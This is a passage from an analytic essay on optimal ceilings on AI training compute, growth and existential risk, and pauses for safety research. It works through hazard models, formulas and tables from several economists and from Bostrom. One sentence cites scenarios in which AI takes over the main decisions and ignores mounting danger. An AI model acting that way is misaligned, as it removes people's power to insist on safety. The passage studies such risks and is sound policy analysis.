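With a = 0.1 and v = 6, the left side is 1.67 percent. If ρ is 2 percent and η is 1, the hazard at the ceiling is about 0.034 percent (1 in 2,900) a year, or 3.3 percent over a century. The AI Futures Project's example of a hazard ceiling, 1 percent a month, is about 350 times as high, but it is meant to apply only for a short period.

The discount rate matters here, although it cancelled out of Jones's rule, because the danger continues after the planner stops and a patient planner counts many more years of it. With a discount rate of 1 percent, the hazard at the ceiling falls to 0.017 percent a year, and with a rate of 0.1 percent it falls to 0.0017 percent. With a hazard elasticity of 1, a planner who didn't discount would cut compute almost to nothing.

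To turn this hazard into an amount of compute, the planner has to know how dangerous today's models are and how quickly the danger grows with compute. Suppose the hazard is now 0.01 percent a year and γ is 2. If the hazard rises in proportion to compute (η = 1), the planner stops at about three times today's compute. If η is only 0.2, so that a tenfold increase in compute raises the hazard by 58 percent, the planner stops at about 9,500 times today's compute. With γ at 1, the two ceilings are 3.3 and about 670,000 times today's compute. Nobody has measured η, and a plausible-looking change in its value moves the ceiling by several orders of magnitude.

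The ceiling can also be below the current level. If today's models already carried a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, with η at 1 and γ at 2, the planner would retire the largest models and cut K by about 60 percent.

### When each advance is the danger

Now suppose that larger models are dangerous only when developers first build them. Let σ be the step hazard per e-fold of compute, meaning the cumulative hazard that society takes on when K grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. A small increase in K still raises utility by a/v percent for each percent of extra compute, and it lowers the chance of survival by σ percent. The planner therefore stops when

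σ = a/v(c)

With a = 0.1 and v = 6, the hazard threshold is 1.67 percent per e-fold. A tenfold increase contains 2.3 e-folds, so the planner stops once the hazard exceeds about 3.8 percent per tenfold increase.

This is Jones's stopping rule in another form. If compute grows at a rate k a year, consumption grows at g = ak and the yearly hazard is δ = σk. Then g/δ equals a/σ whatever k is, so v = g/δ and σ = a/v are the same condition. If compute grows fivefold a year, consumption at the stopping point is growing by 16 percent a year and the yearly hazard is 2.7 percent. If compute only doubles each year, the figures are 6.9 percent and 1.2 percent. Slower growth in compute delays the date at which the planner stops without changing the level of compute at that point.

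The same logic applies to a state hazard. At the ceiling, one more e-fold of compute would add roughly 0.034 percentage points to the yearly hazard. With discounting, a permanent hazard counts for about 49 years, and 49 times 0.034 percent is again 1.67 percent. If an AI system carried both kinds of danger, their combined added risk would have to stay within this limit, so the planner would stop earlier than either calculation suggests by itself.

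The table shows how much hazard the planner tolerates under different assumptions, with ρ at 2 percent and η at 1. Each hazard column assumes the other kind of hazard is absent.

| a | Consumption (today = 1) | γ | v(c) | Step hazard per tenfold increase | State hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | any | 6 | 0.8% | 0.007% |
| 0.1 | 1 | any | 6 | 3.8% | 0.034% |
| 0.3 | 1 | any | 6 | 11.5% | 0.11% |
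| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 6.7 | 3.4% | 0.030% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 13 | 1.8% | 0.016% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 8.3 | 2.8% | 0.024% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 69 | 0.3% | 0.003% |

The tolerated hazard is roughly proportional to a, so anyone who thinks compute does little for living standards should want a much lower ceiling. The curvature γ makes no difference at today's income, because v is 6 for any γ, but it matters a great deal once people are richer. At ten times today's consumption, a planner with γ = 2 tolerates less than a tenth of the hazard it tolerates now.

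Toby Ord estimates a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, which includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. If the planner treats all of this risk as extinction risk, and it is spread evenly over the next three tenfold increases in compute, each increase carries a cumulative hazard of 3.5 percent. That is slightly less than the 3.8 percent the planner accepts today. With γ at 2, the planner roughly doubles compute and then stops, because higher consumption has raised v enough that further growth is not worth the risk. With γ at 1, the planner stops at about 260 times today's compute.

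If the hazard is lower, the gap between the two planners is much larger. At 1 percent per e-fold, Jones's benchmark ratio of 10 applies, and the planner with γ at 2 stops when consumption is 1.57 times today's, while the planner with γ at 1 stops at 55 times. Since consumption rises only with the tenth root of compute, the first planner stops at about 92 times today's compute and the second at about 2 × 10^17 times, a ceiling too high to limit anyone in practice.

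A step hazard also changes what the planner should do after overshooting. In *Accounting for global warming risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 1996), greenhouse gases trigger a disaster when they pass a level that nobody knows in advance. This is a step hazard because only reaching new levels of pollution is dangerous. Tsur and Zemel found an interval of best levels rather than a single one. The planner keeps pollution where it is if it starts inside the interval, and otherwise moves it to the nearest end.

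Tsur and Zemel explain in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events* that the interval exists because society has already survived every level it has reached, so it can be certain of avoiding the threshold by going no further. When the danger also depends on chance events, such as weather or disease, surviving a level once doesn't make it safe, and the interval shrinks to isolated points.

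A planner who faced only a step hazard and had already gone too far would stop increasing compute but keep the existing models. The risk of building them has passed, so giving them up would reduce consumption without making anyone safer. A planner who faced a state hazard would reduce compute to the ceiling. Two people could therefore agree that AI has gone too far and still disagree about whether to retire the largest models. The planner who stops may never find out whether stopping was necessary, since the unknown threshold might lie just above the ceiling or far beyond it.

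### When there is no ceiling to find

A ceiling exists only if the harm from more compute eventually exceeds the benefit. When the hazard elasticity is constant and positive, a/v falls as K rises because people get richer, and ηh/(ρ + h) rises because the hazard does. The two are equal at exactly one level of K, and every planner should stop there.

If the state hazard doesn't depend on K, then η is zero and the planner never reaches a ceiling, however large the hazard is. A hazard of 5 percent a year from existing AI systems would be a reason to make them safer or stop using them, if either would help, but not to limit the size of the next model. A constant step hazard, however, always leads to a ceiling eventually, because a planner who stops avoids all the remaining steps. That ceiling may be as high as 2 × 10^17 times today's compute.

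A state hazard that rises at first and then levels off is harder to deal with. AI might behave this way if a model above some level of capability could already do fatal harm, so that further capability added little to the danger. One of Growiec and Prettner's hazard functions also levels off. Suppose that

h(K) = h̄K/(K + m)

where h̄ is the level at which the hazard settles, and m is set so that the hazard at today's compute is 0.01 percent a year. With h̄ at 0.2 percent, γ at 2 and ρ at 2 percent, welfare changes as follows:

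| Compute (today = 1) | Hazard per year | Welfare, W(K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 298.5 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 301 |
| 150 | 0.18% | 294 |
| 20,000 | 0.20% | 301 |
| without limit | 0.20% | 318 |

A planner who looks only at small changes stops at four times today's compute. Welfare then falls until about 150 times today's compute and returns to its earlier peak only at about 20,000 times. Beyond that point, it keeps rising with compute because the hazard has almost stopped rising while consumption still grows. The sensible choices are therefore an early ceiling or none.

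Whether the planner should stop early or never stop depends on h̄, the level at which the hazard settles. In this example, never stopping is better if h̄ is below about 0.33 percent a year. At 1 percent, welfare would approach 233 as compute grew without limit, so the planner should stop at about three times today's compute. If h̄ is 0.2 percent, lowering the discount rate from 2 percent to 1 percent changes the better choice from never stopping to stopping early. If γ is 1, utility has no upper bound, and never stopping is better at any h̄, provided that compute can grow without limit.

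Cropper found the same difficulty with radioactive waste. Once the stock of waste is large, each further increase adds less to the chance of disaster, so a small cleanup is no longer worth the cost. The model can then have one steady state with little pollution and another with a lot, and the better choice depends on where society starts. Under some assumptions, Cropper found no steady state at all. Polasky and colleagues also could not rule out multiple steady states in their fishery model.

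The starting point matters for compute too, if developers can raise it only gradually. A planner at four times today's compute would have to go through the bad stretch before reaching the benefits, and would have to believe that the hazard levels off. A planner at 20,000 times today's compute is already past that stretch. The same beliefs about AI could therefore justify a ceiling today, but continued growth if compute had already grown that far.

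### Why the right ceiling would move

Even if there is only one ceiling, it stays in place only as long as everything else in the condition does. One thing that changes is safety knowledge. Gan treats it as a stock that researchers build up and that scales down the hazard of every later model. In this form, the hazard is

h = h₀K^η × e^(−S)

where S is safety knowledge and h₀ is the hazard today. Adding 0.69 to S, the natural logarithm of 2, halves the hazard at any given level of compute.

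When S rises, the hazard that the planner tolerates hardly changes, but K can grow larger before reaching it. In the example with a hazard of 0.01 percent today, γ = 2 and η = 1, halving the hazard raises the ceiling from 3 to about 5.6 times today's compute. With η = 0.2, it raises the ceiling from 9,500 to about 90,000 times today's compute. Safety research therefore has a larger effect on the best ceiling when danger rises slowly with compute.

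Rising wealth has the opposite effect and lowers the best ceiling. If the rest of the economy makes people 2 percent richer each year while safety knowledge stays constant, the best ceiling falls by about 45 percent over thirty years with γ at 2 and η at 1. With γ at 1, it falls by only 9 percent. These figures come from recalculating the ceiling as if growth had just ended. A planner who expected further growth would have slightly more to lose and would set the ceiling somewhat lower.

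A fixed ceiling is therefore optimal only if safety knowledge and wealth both stay constant or their effects cancel out. With γ at 2 and growth of 2 percent, researchers would have to reduce the hazard at a given level of compute by about 2 percent a year to offset the effect of rising wealth. The ceiling should rise if they reduced the hazard faster and fall if they reduced it more slowly. Algorithmic progress would also affect the optimal ceiling, because it changes what a given amount of compute can do.

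If the danger is purely a step hazard, the ceiling should never be lowered. Rising wealth makes a planner who has stopped even less willing to continue, but it is no reason to retire existing models. The ceiling should rise if safety knowledge improves enough to make the next step worth taking.

A hazard ceiling would handle progress in safety better than a compute ceiling, because it would let compute rise as researchers made larger models safer, without anyone having to work out a new number of operations. But the hazard ceiling could not stay constant forever either. When the tolerated hazard is small, it is close to ρa/(ηv), so it halves when v, the value of a year of life, doubles. With γ at 2 and growth of 2 percent a year, v doubles in about thirty years.

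## Does stopping growth lower the total risk?

A planner who discounts the future may accept a small permanent hazard at a compute ceiling, even though that hazard makes eventual catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how fast technology should advance if the only aim is to minimize the cumulative hazard. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they find that this rate is typically positive and possibly high. Below it, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

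### Time spent at each level

Let A be the general level of technology, and suppose that the hazard δ(A) depends on nothing else. If technology advances at speed Ȧ, crossing a small range dA takes dA/Ȧ years, and each of those years carries the hazard δ(A). Adding up all the levels gives the cumulative hazard:

H = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

The speed is in the denominator, so faster progress through any range of technology reduces the danger that society accumulates there.

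Suppose technology has to double three times before the world is safe. The hazard is 0.1 percent a year during the first doubling, 0.4 percent during the second and 0.1 percent during the third. A doubling takes about 35 years at 2 percent growth and half as long at 4 percent.

| Stage | Hazard per year | Cumulative hazard, 2% growth | Cumulative hazard, 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 0.1% | 0.035 | 0.0175 |
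| Second doubling | 0.4% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Third doubling | 0.1% | 0.035 | 0.0175 |
| Afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.21 | 0.105 |

The overall chance of catastrophe is 19 percent with slow growth and 10 percent with fast growth. In the first 35 years, however, the risk is 8 percent on the fast path and 3 percent on the slow one, because fast growth reaches the dangerous middle stage sooner. People living through those years could easily conclude that fast growth is more dangerous, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an illusion of risky growth.

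A society that stopped growing today would face a hazard of 0.1 percent a year forever. After 105 years, when the slow path reaches safety, the stopped society's cumulative risk would be 10 percent, about half that of the slow path. The two risks would be equal after 210 years, and after a thousand years the stopped society would have had a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. Aschenbrenner made the same point for a general audience in *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, where he warned that we would "stagnate at this high level of risk".

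Going back to an earlier, safer state would not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may well have been lower then, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in disaster.

The argument holds only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain in the long run, whatever the rate of growth.

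It also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Suppose instead that the hazard is proportional to the level of technology, but safety measures improve on their own timetable, so that the hazard at a given level of technology falls like 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is finite. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the probability of long-run survival is zero. Acceleration is dangerous for the same reason if AI safety research takes a fixed number of years, however quickly AI improves.

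### Wealth that pays for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation of why the hazard would fall goes back to Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016). As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes it, inventors in Jones's model can work on ordinary technology or on safety technology. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so society eventually moves its inventors to safety technology and accepts slower growth. One version of the model treats invention as Russian roulette, in which each new technology has some chance of killing everyone.

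Aschenbrenner (2019), in a draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, applied this idea to the hazard over time. In the model, the hazard rises with total production of consumer goods and falls with that of safety goods. Growth always helps if safety goods have the stronger effect, while catastrophe is inevitable if consumer goods have a much stronger effect. In between, the hazard rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich enough to pay for safety. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and the best-known example is pollution. The 2020 working paper kept this result and the warning that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future.

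The later model with Trammell is simpler. Technology grows at a constant rate g, and A is also the most that society could consume. The planner chooses the share x that people actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but risky process or by paying for pandemic detection. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α says how strongly technology raises the hazard and β how strongly restraint lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, so technology always makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. They also assume that β is greater than both α and 1. With β above α, a society that kept its consumption constant and put all further gains into safety would get steadily safer. Otherwise, only a collapse of consumption could prevent eventual catastrophe.

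At first the planner consumes everything, because consumption is valuable and the future is not yet worth much, and the hazard rises at the rate αg. Later, the planner cuts consumption until one percent more of it would bring as much utility as the extra hazard would destroy. In symbols, with C for consumption and V for the expected value of the future,

C^(1−γ) = βδV

If γ is above 1, V has an upper limit because utility does, while the left side keeps shrinking as people get richer. The hazard therefore has to shrink too, and in the long run it falls at the rate

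g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

When γ is above 1, the hazard falls exponentially, so the area under the hazard curve is finite and humanity has a positive chance of surviving for good. When γ is 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the area to be finite. When γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive constant. Lasting survival is thus possible only if γ is above 1, even though the planner may be quite impatient.

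Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ at 1.5, growth and the discount rate both at 2 percent, α at 1 and β at 2. They set today's hazard at about 0.1 percent a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. In this example, the hazard peaks at just under 0.2 percent in about 25 years, and the chance of lasting survival from today is about 65 percent.

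More than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak, because the hazard rate falls by only 0.4 percent a year in the long run. A rough calculation with the same formulas suggests that, a century after the peak, the planner gives up about 70 percent of potential consumption. Consumption still doubles over that century, but a reader who doubts that any government would sacrifice that much has reason to doubt the 65 percent figure as well.

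A permanent doubling of growth would at least halve the cumulative hazard and raise the chance of survival to 80 percent or more. Halving growth would lower the chance of survival to 42 percent at most. An immediate, one-time gain of ten years of progress would raise it by only 0.7 percentage points, the same effect as safety measures that made the hazard 2.6 percent lower at every date.

Growth can also be too slow without ever stopping. If technology grows in proportion to t^k, and not exponentially, survival is possible only when

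k > (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1))

With the simulation's numbers, catastrophe is certain unless k is above 5. It would therefore be certain if technology improved by the same amount every year (k = 1), just as it is under stagnation.

In this model, growth reduces the danger mainly because it leads to severe regulation sooner, so none of this is an argument against regulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly say that their paper does not support keeping x close to 1.

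### Who would pay?

Thorstad, a philosopher, rejects this argument, though he considers it the best one for a "time of perils", the idea that danger is unusually high now and will later be very low. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, lists three of his reasons. The first is that Aschenbrenner's original model ties the danger to consumption, although the worst risks probably come from technology itself. The ability to make a deadly virus, for example, grows with biological knowledge, not with consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that their current model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They are right on this point, because technology raises the hazard directly in that model.

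Thorstad's second reason is that more work on safety may not be enough to contain the danger. Harris gives the example of asteroids. Deflecting them would take new technology that mining companies and armies would also use, which might raise the risk of an impact. In the current model, this doubt means that β is no greater than α, which the authors assume is false. They argue that growth would otherwise be irrelevant to survival, but that isn't evidence for the assumption. α and β also don't have to stay constant. Early safety methods might be weak and later ones strong, so historical data on either number would be a poor guide to how advanced AI behaves.

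The third reason is that real societies may not act as the planner does. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, broadens this objection in a passage that another reader quotes in the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft. He argues that modeling a single planner is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A planner for the whole world would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, yet several countries have them. Countries build dangerous things because they fear being conquered, and greater wealth does not remove that fear. Even without that fear, a country that pays for safety gets only a small share of the benefit.

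Dividing the simulated world into equal countries shows how much the last problem matters. Each country bears the full cost of its own restraint but counts only its own share of the benefit. With five countries, the chance of lasting survival falls from 65 percent to roughly 25 percent. With 25 countries, it is about 1 percent, and the hazard peaks at nearly 2 percent a year. Growth still helps, because each country eventually gets rich enough to restrain itself. But doubling the growth rate would raise the 1 percent only to somewhat over 10 percent, a much smaller gain than cooperation would bring.

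Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that a bad enough policy failure would reverse their conclusion, but they argue that it would have to be lasting as well as severe, since growth makes safety more affordable whenever policy responds to wealth at all. The extended simulation shows that this argument holds for free-riding, but it doesn't answer Shulman's stronger claim that competition makes countries take risks however rich they are. If he is right, the hazard never starts to fall and the 65 percent disappears. A later section discusses rivalry.

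The wealth argument also depends on people remaining able to buy safety. In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, AI takes over the main decisions and does nothing about the growing danger, so faster growth only raises the hazard. For the argument to apply to AI, people would have to get rich enough to insist on safety before they lost the power to do so.

### When the advance itself is dangerous

In the models discussed so far, the danger comes from technology that already exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add step hazard, the danger from developing new technology, by multiplying the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress. With policy held constant, the danger that society accumulates at each level of technology is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to this danger, as in Jones's models. If ζ is below 1, faster progress is safer.

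If ζ is above 1, the hazard is convex in speed, so doubling the pace more than doubles the danger per year. This could happen if researchers run many experiments at once and have no time to learn from one before starting the next. Faster progress then raises the cumulative step hazard but still reduces the cumulative state hazard, so an intermediate speed is safest.

That speed is easy to find when the two hazards have simple forms. Let s be the yearly state hazard and kg^ζ the yearly step hazard, where k is a constant. Technology takes 1/g years to grow by a factor of e, so the cumulative hazard over each such stretch is s/g + kg^(ζ−1). It is smallest at

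g* = [s/(k(ζ − 1))]^(1/ζ)

If ζ is 2, the two hazards are equal at this growth rate. The table uses a state hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a step hazard that equals it when growth is 2 percent.

| Growth per year | State hazard per e-fold | Step hazard per e-fold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.213 |
| 1% | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4% | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
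| 8% | 0.013 | 0.200 | 0.213 |

With a state hazard a hundred times smaller, the safest growth rate would be 0.2 percent a year. This rate gets closer to zero as the state hazard shrinks, but stays positive as long as there is any state hazard.

The December 2025 version states this result in general terms, and 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes the passage. 2PM concludes that caution belongs "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking". That doesn't follow, because in the example a society growing at 8 percent a year would halve its danger by slowing to 2 percent. Whether AI is now advancing faster or slower than its safest speed depends on s, k and ζ, and nobody has measured any of them.

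Policy can make speed safer than this suggests. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the cumulative hazard as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

In the simulation, the limit is 5, so even strongly convex step hazard would not make faster growth dangerous. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this model exaggerates the effect, because it assumes that a safety measure protects against any number of simultaneous experiments for the same price. That is true of testing sewage for new viruses, but protective equipment has to be bought for every laboratory. The limit is also only 1 until the sacrifices begin, which in the simulation happens 25 years from now.

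### When a permanent ceiling is safer

These formulas give the safest growth rate for a society that will eventually pass through every level of technology. A ceiling removes the higher levels, so slowing down and stopping can have opposite effects on risk. For instance, if step hazard is the only hazard and ζ is below 1, slower progress is more dangerous than faster progress, but stopping completely is safest.

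Let Q be the cumulative hazard after a permanent stop, and R the cumulative hazard, of both kinds, from the same date if progress continued. A ceiling lowers the total risk exactly when Q is less than R. If existing technology is perfectly safe, Q is zero and any danger from further progress is a reason to stop. If the hazard after the stop falls fast enough for Q to be finite, the ceiling may still be safer. But if the hazard stays constant above zero, Q is infinite, and a ceiling cannot improve the chance of surviving forever.

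Stopping growth can still delay a catastrophe for a long time. If Shulman's pessimism is correct and wealth never buys safety, the hazard in the simulation would rise by 2 percent a year from today's 0.1 percent, and the chance of having survived would fall to one half after 135 years. If growth stopped today, that would take 693 years. Both societies would eventually suffer a catastrophe, but the one that stopped growing would probably last five times as long.

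In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, Benjamin Todd asked whether the expected number of lives matters more than the chance of surviving indefinitely. Aschenbrenner replied that worlds in which humanity survives for a very long time are so much more valuable that they dominate the comparison, though he wanted to think more about cases with a long but finite future. His answer is persuasive only to someone who gives substantial weight to the distant future and believes lasting safety is achievable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a planner who cares mainly about the next century has a better reason to slow down.

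The size of today's state hazard also matters. In the same discussion, a commenter, riceissa, objected that a halt would make the world much safer because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Trammell replied that if the current hazard is, for example, 1 percent a century, most of it probably comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear weapons, so stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8 percent. Toby Ord's much higher estimate for this century, about 19 percent for all man-made risks, mostly reflects technologies that do not exist yet.

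Trammell's numbers imply that a halt would do little about present dangers, but they also strengthen the case for a long halt. A 19 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.21. At 0.8 percent a century, a society that stopped growing would take about 2,600 years to accumulate the same hazard. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, raises the more general worry that the case for growth may fail if risk is low today and will peak very high, perhaps because of AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can answer that humanity has to cross that peak eventually to reach lasting safety, but a society with 2,600 years to prepare might cross it at much lower risk.

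For AI, whether stopping growth lowers the total risk depends on how much of the danger is state hazard. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that half of it is during a rapid takeoff, but the powerful future models in that scenario would be far more dangerous to keep running than today's. A ceiling set before anyone builds such models would therefore leave a smaller state hazard in place than one set afterwards.

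A ceiling on training compute would also leave most other technology free to advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that holding back one dangerous technology while supporting protective ones may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all technological progress. In their model, a ban on a risky production process counts as a sacrifice for safety, which is what makes the hazard fall. If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year when the ceiling takes effect, and better safety measures and rising wealth then reduce it by 2 percent a year, Q is only 0.05. That is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe over all time, compared with 19 percent on the slower of the two growth paths in the first example.

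Those who oppose a ceiling would have to argue that the hazard wouldn't fall this way without larger models. They might be right if advanced AI turned out to be the best defence against engineered pandemics or nuclear war. If the ceiling slowed the yearly fall in the hazard from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, Q would be 0.25, and continuing to grow at 2 percent would be slightly safer than stopping.

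## Is a pause for safety research better than a permanent ceiling?

A planner could pause, use the time to lower the hazard, and then proceed. In most of the models that include this option, some finite pause is better than stopping forever, but the best length is months in some models and decades in others.

### The value of a month's delay

Let q be the probability that launching the next generation of AI causes an irreversible catastrophe, and suppose safety research lowers q by a proportion f each year. While people wait, they enjoy wellbeing u per year and face a background catastrophe hazard δ, which includes any state hazard from AI already in use. V is the value of the future after a successful launch, and ρ is the discount rate.

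Launching today is worth (1 − q)V. A month's delay makes the launch safer, which is worth fqV/12, and it gives everyone another month of life before they take the gamble, which is worth u/12. It also postpones the benefits and exposes people to the background hazard, at a cost of (ρ + δ)(1 − q)V/12. The twelfths cancel, so the planner should keep waiting as long as

fqV + u > (ρ + δ)(1 − q)V

Never launching is worth u/(ρ + δ). If the only choice were now or never, the planner would therefore accept any risk up to p* = 1 − u/((ρ + δ)V). When waiting is possible, it should end once the risk has fallen to

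q* = p* × (ρ + δ)/(f + ρ + δ)

With a discount rate of 2 percent, a background hazard of 0.1 percent and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the fraction on the right is 0.17. A planner who would accept a 10 percent risk if the only choice were to launch now or never should instead wait until the risk is 1.7 percent. Falling from 10 percent to that level takes about 17 years. If research makes no progress, f is zero and q* equals p*, so the planner either launches at once or never does.

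The formula assumes that living standards stay constant during the wait. In Jones's second model, they grow by 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it. With γ at 2, the now-or-never cutoff in that model is a risk of 4.9 percent, at which launching immediately and never launching are equally good. If research lowers the risk from that level by 10 percent a year, the planner does best to wait about 13 years and launch at a risk of 1.2 percent, which is worth 2 percent more than either alternative.

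### Houlden's pause

Houlden makes two changes to Jones's first model, in which the planner chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. The first lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year when the AI is off. Jones had assumed no growth without AI, which overstated the benefit of AI. With γ just above 1, AI growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent a year, the best period of use drops from 37 years to 15, and the total risk the planner accepts drops from 31 percent to 14 percent. With γ at 2, a planner who discounts at less than 7 percent a year never switches the AI on. If AI brings growth of 30 percent, the change matters much less, because 2 percent growth is small by comparison.

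The second change is a pause before deployment, during which the yearly hazard falls exponentially. Houlden's original table of optimal pauses showed no pause in some cases because the program had found only a local optimum, a choice better than similar ones but not the best overall. Houlden corrected the error in August 2025, and the new code gives a pause in cases where the table had shown none.

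Solving the model afresh shows how long the best pause can be. Suppose that γ is 2, AI brings growth of 30 percent, and its hazard starts at 1 percent a year and falls by about 10 percent for each year of pause. A planner who discounts at 2 percent should pause for about 14 years and then run the AI for six. If no pause were possible, the planner should run it for only two and a half years. The pause lowers the total risk from 2.4 percent to 1.5 percent, even though the AI runs for longer. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the best pause is between five and six years. Pausing raises welfare by only about 1 percent at the lower discount rate and 0.2 percent at the higher one, because with γ at 2 the planner would not run the AI for long even without a pause.

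Houlden warns that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people also invest in safety research, so f depends on that investment as well as on time.

### Whose deaths count as a cost of waiting?

Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom summarises, weighs the background hazard against the one-off danger of launching superintelligence. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The planner cares only about the chance that humanity survives and flourishes in the long run. There is then no discounting and no value in the waiting years themselves, so p* is 1 and the rule shrinks to

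q* = δ/(f + δ)

If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, the planner launches when the launch risk is about 1 percent. If that risk starts at 20 percent, it takes thirty years to fall that far. The planner eventually launches, however dangerous the AI is, because a constant background hazard would otherwise make extinction certain.

A government that feared nuclear attack might put its own yearly hazard at 1 percent, and its cutoff for launching would then be 9 percent. Better safety research could backfire in this case, because a new technique that cut the launch risk from 12 percent to 6 percent would lead the government to launch immediately, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

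Bostrom counts only people who are alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, so each month of delay costs roughly five million lives that a successful superintelligence might have saved. With 40 years of life remaining on average, a person's yearly chance of dying is 2.5 percent, which is 25 times the background hazard in the previous example. These deaths make waiting far more expensive. Bostrom finds these optimal delays when people don't discount future years of life:

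| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

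The planner waits longest when the initial risk is high and safety research is slow but still useful. Fast research soon lowers the risk enough to launch, while very slow research lowers it too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. Discounting at 3 percent lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the centuries of life that a successful launch would bring. With an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, discounting at this rate makes the planner wait 29 years instead of launching at once. With the same risk and discount rate but no safety progress, the planner never launches. But discounting can shorten the wait if a successful launch would make life much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

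Under Bostrom's formula, with safety progress of 10 percent a year and no discounting, the planner would launch once the chance of killing everyone fell to 19 percent. Someone with ten years left to live would accept a 48 percent risk, while someone with sixty years left would accept 13 percent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

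If medicine reduced death rates without AGI, fewer people would die during a pause. In Bostrom's most dangerous scenario, a planner who discounts at 1.5 percent would then be justified in pausing for 43 years.

### Pausing late

Bostrom also allows the speed of safety progress to change. He assumes that it speeds up when AGI arrives, because researchers can then study AGI itself instead of weaker systems and use it in their research, but that it soon slows again. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the following year, and 5 percent and later 2 percent after that. The best pause after AGI arrives is four months if the initial risk is 5 percent, nine months if it is 20 percent and just over a year if it is 50 percent.

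If the planner can also speed up development before AGI, Bostrom often recommends doing so to reach the productive stage earlier. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a compute ceiling below the level needed for AGI would stop development too early, since safety researchers would never get the system they most need to study.

The advice depends on numbers that Bostrom chose for illustration. It also assumes that an AGI adds little danger while it is kept in a laboratory before deployment. If training the AGI accounts for much of the step hazard, as Gan assumes for stronger models, the planner has to take that risk before the burst of safety progress begins. A pause just short of AGI would then be safer, even if safety research went more slowly.

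### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations and most of what living people want besides a long and pleasant life. Many people would turn down a thousand years of life if it came with a large risk of everyone dying, and Haggstrom thinks it paternalistic to override them. He would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

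Commenters on LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, pressed him on future people. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he regards the view as one element of a more plausible mixture, not as a complete ethics, and that voters and governments already give far less weight to people who don't exist yet than to those who do. Another commenter defended him, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not, when asked directly, rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

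That evidence suggests that people give future generations limited weight rather than none, and even limited weight changes the answer. If extinction is ten times as bad as the loss of everyone's remaining years, the highest risk at which Bostrom's planner should launch falls from 19 percent to about 2 percent. If the planner counts future people fully, ordinary deaths no longer affect the calculation, as in *The Paradox of Doom*, and the cutoff returns to 1 percent, with a wait of thirty years. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that, from this perspective, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

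### Paying for safety

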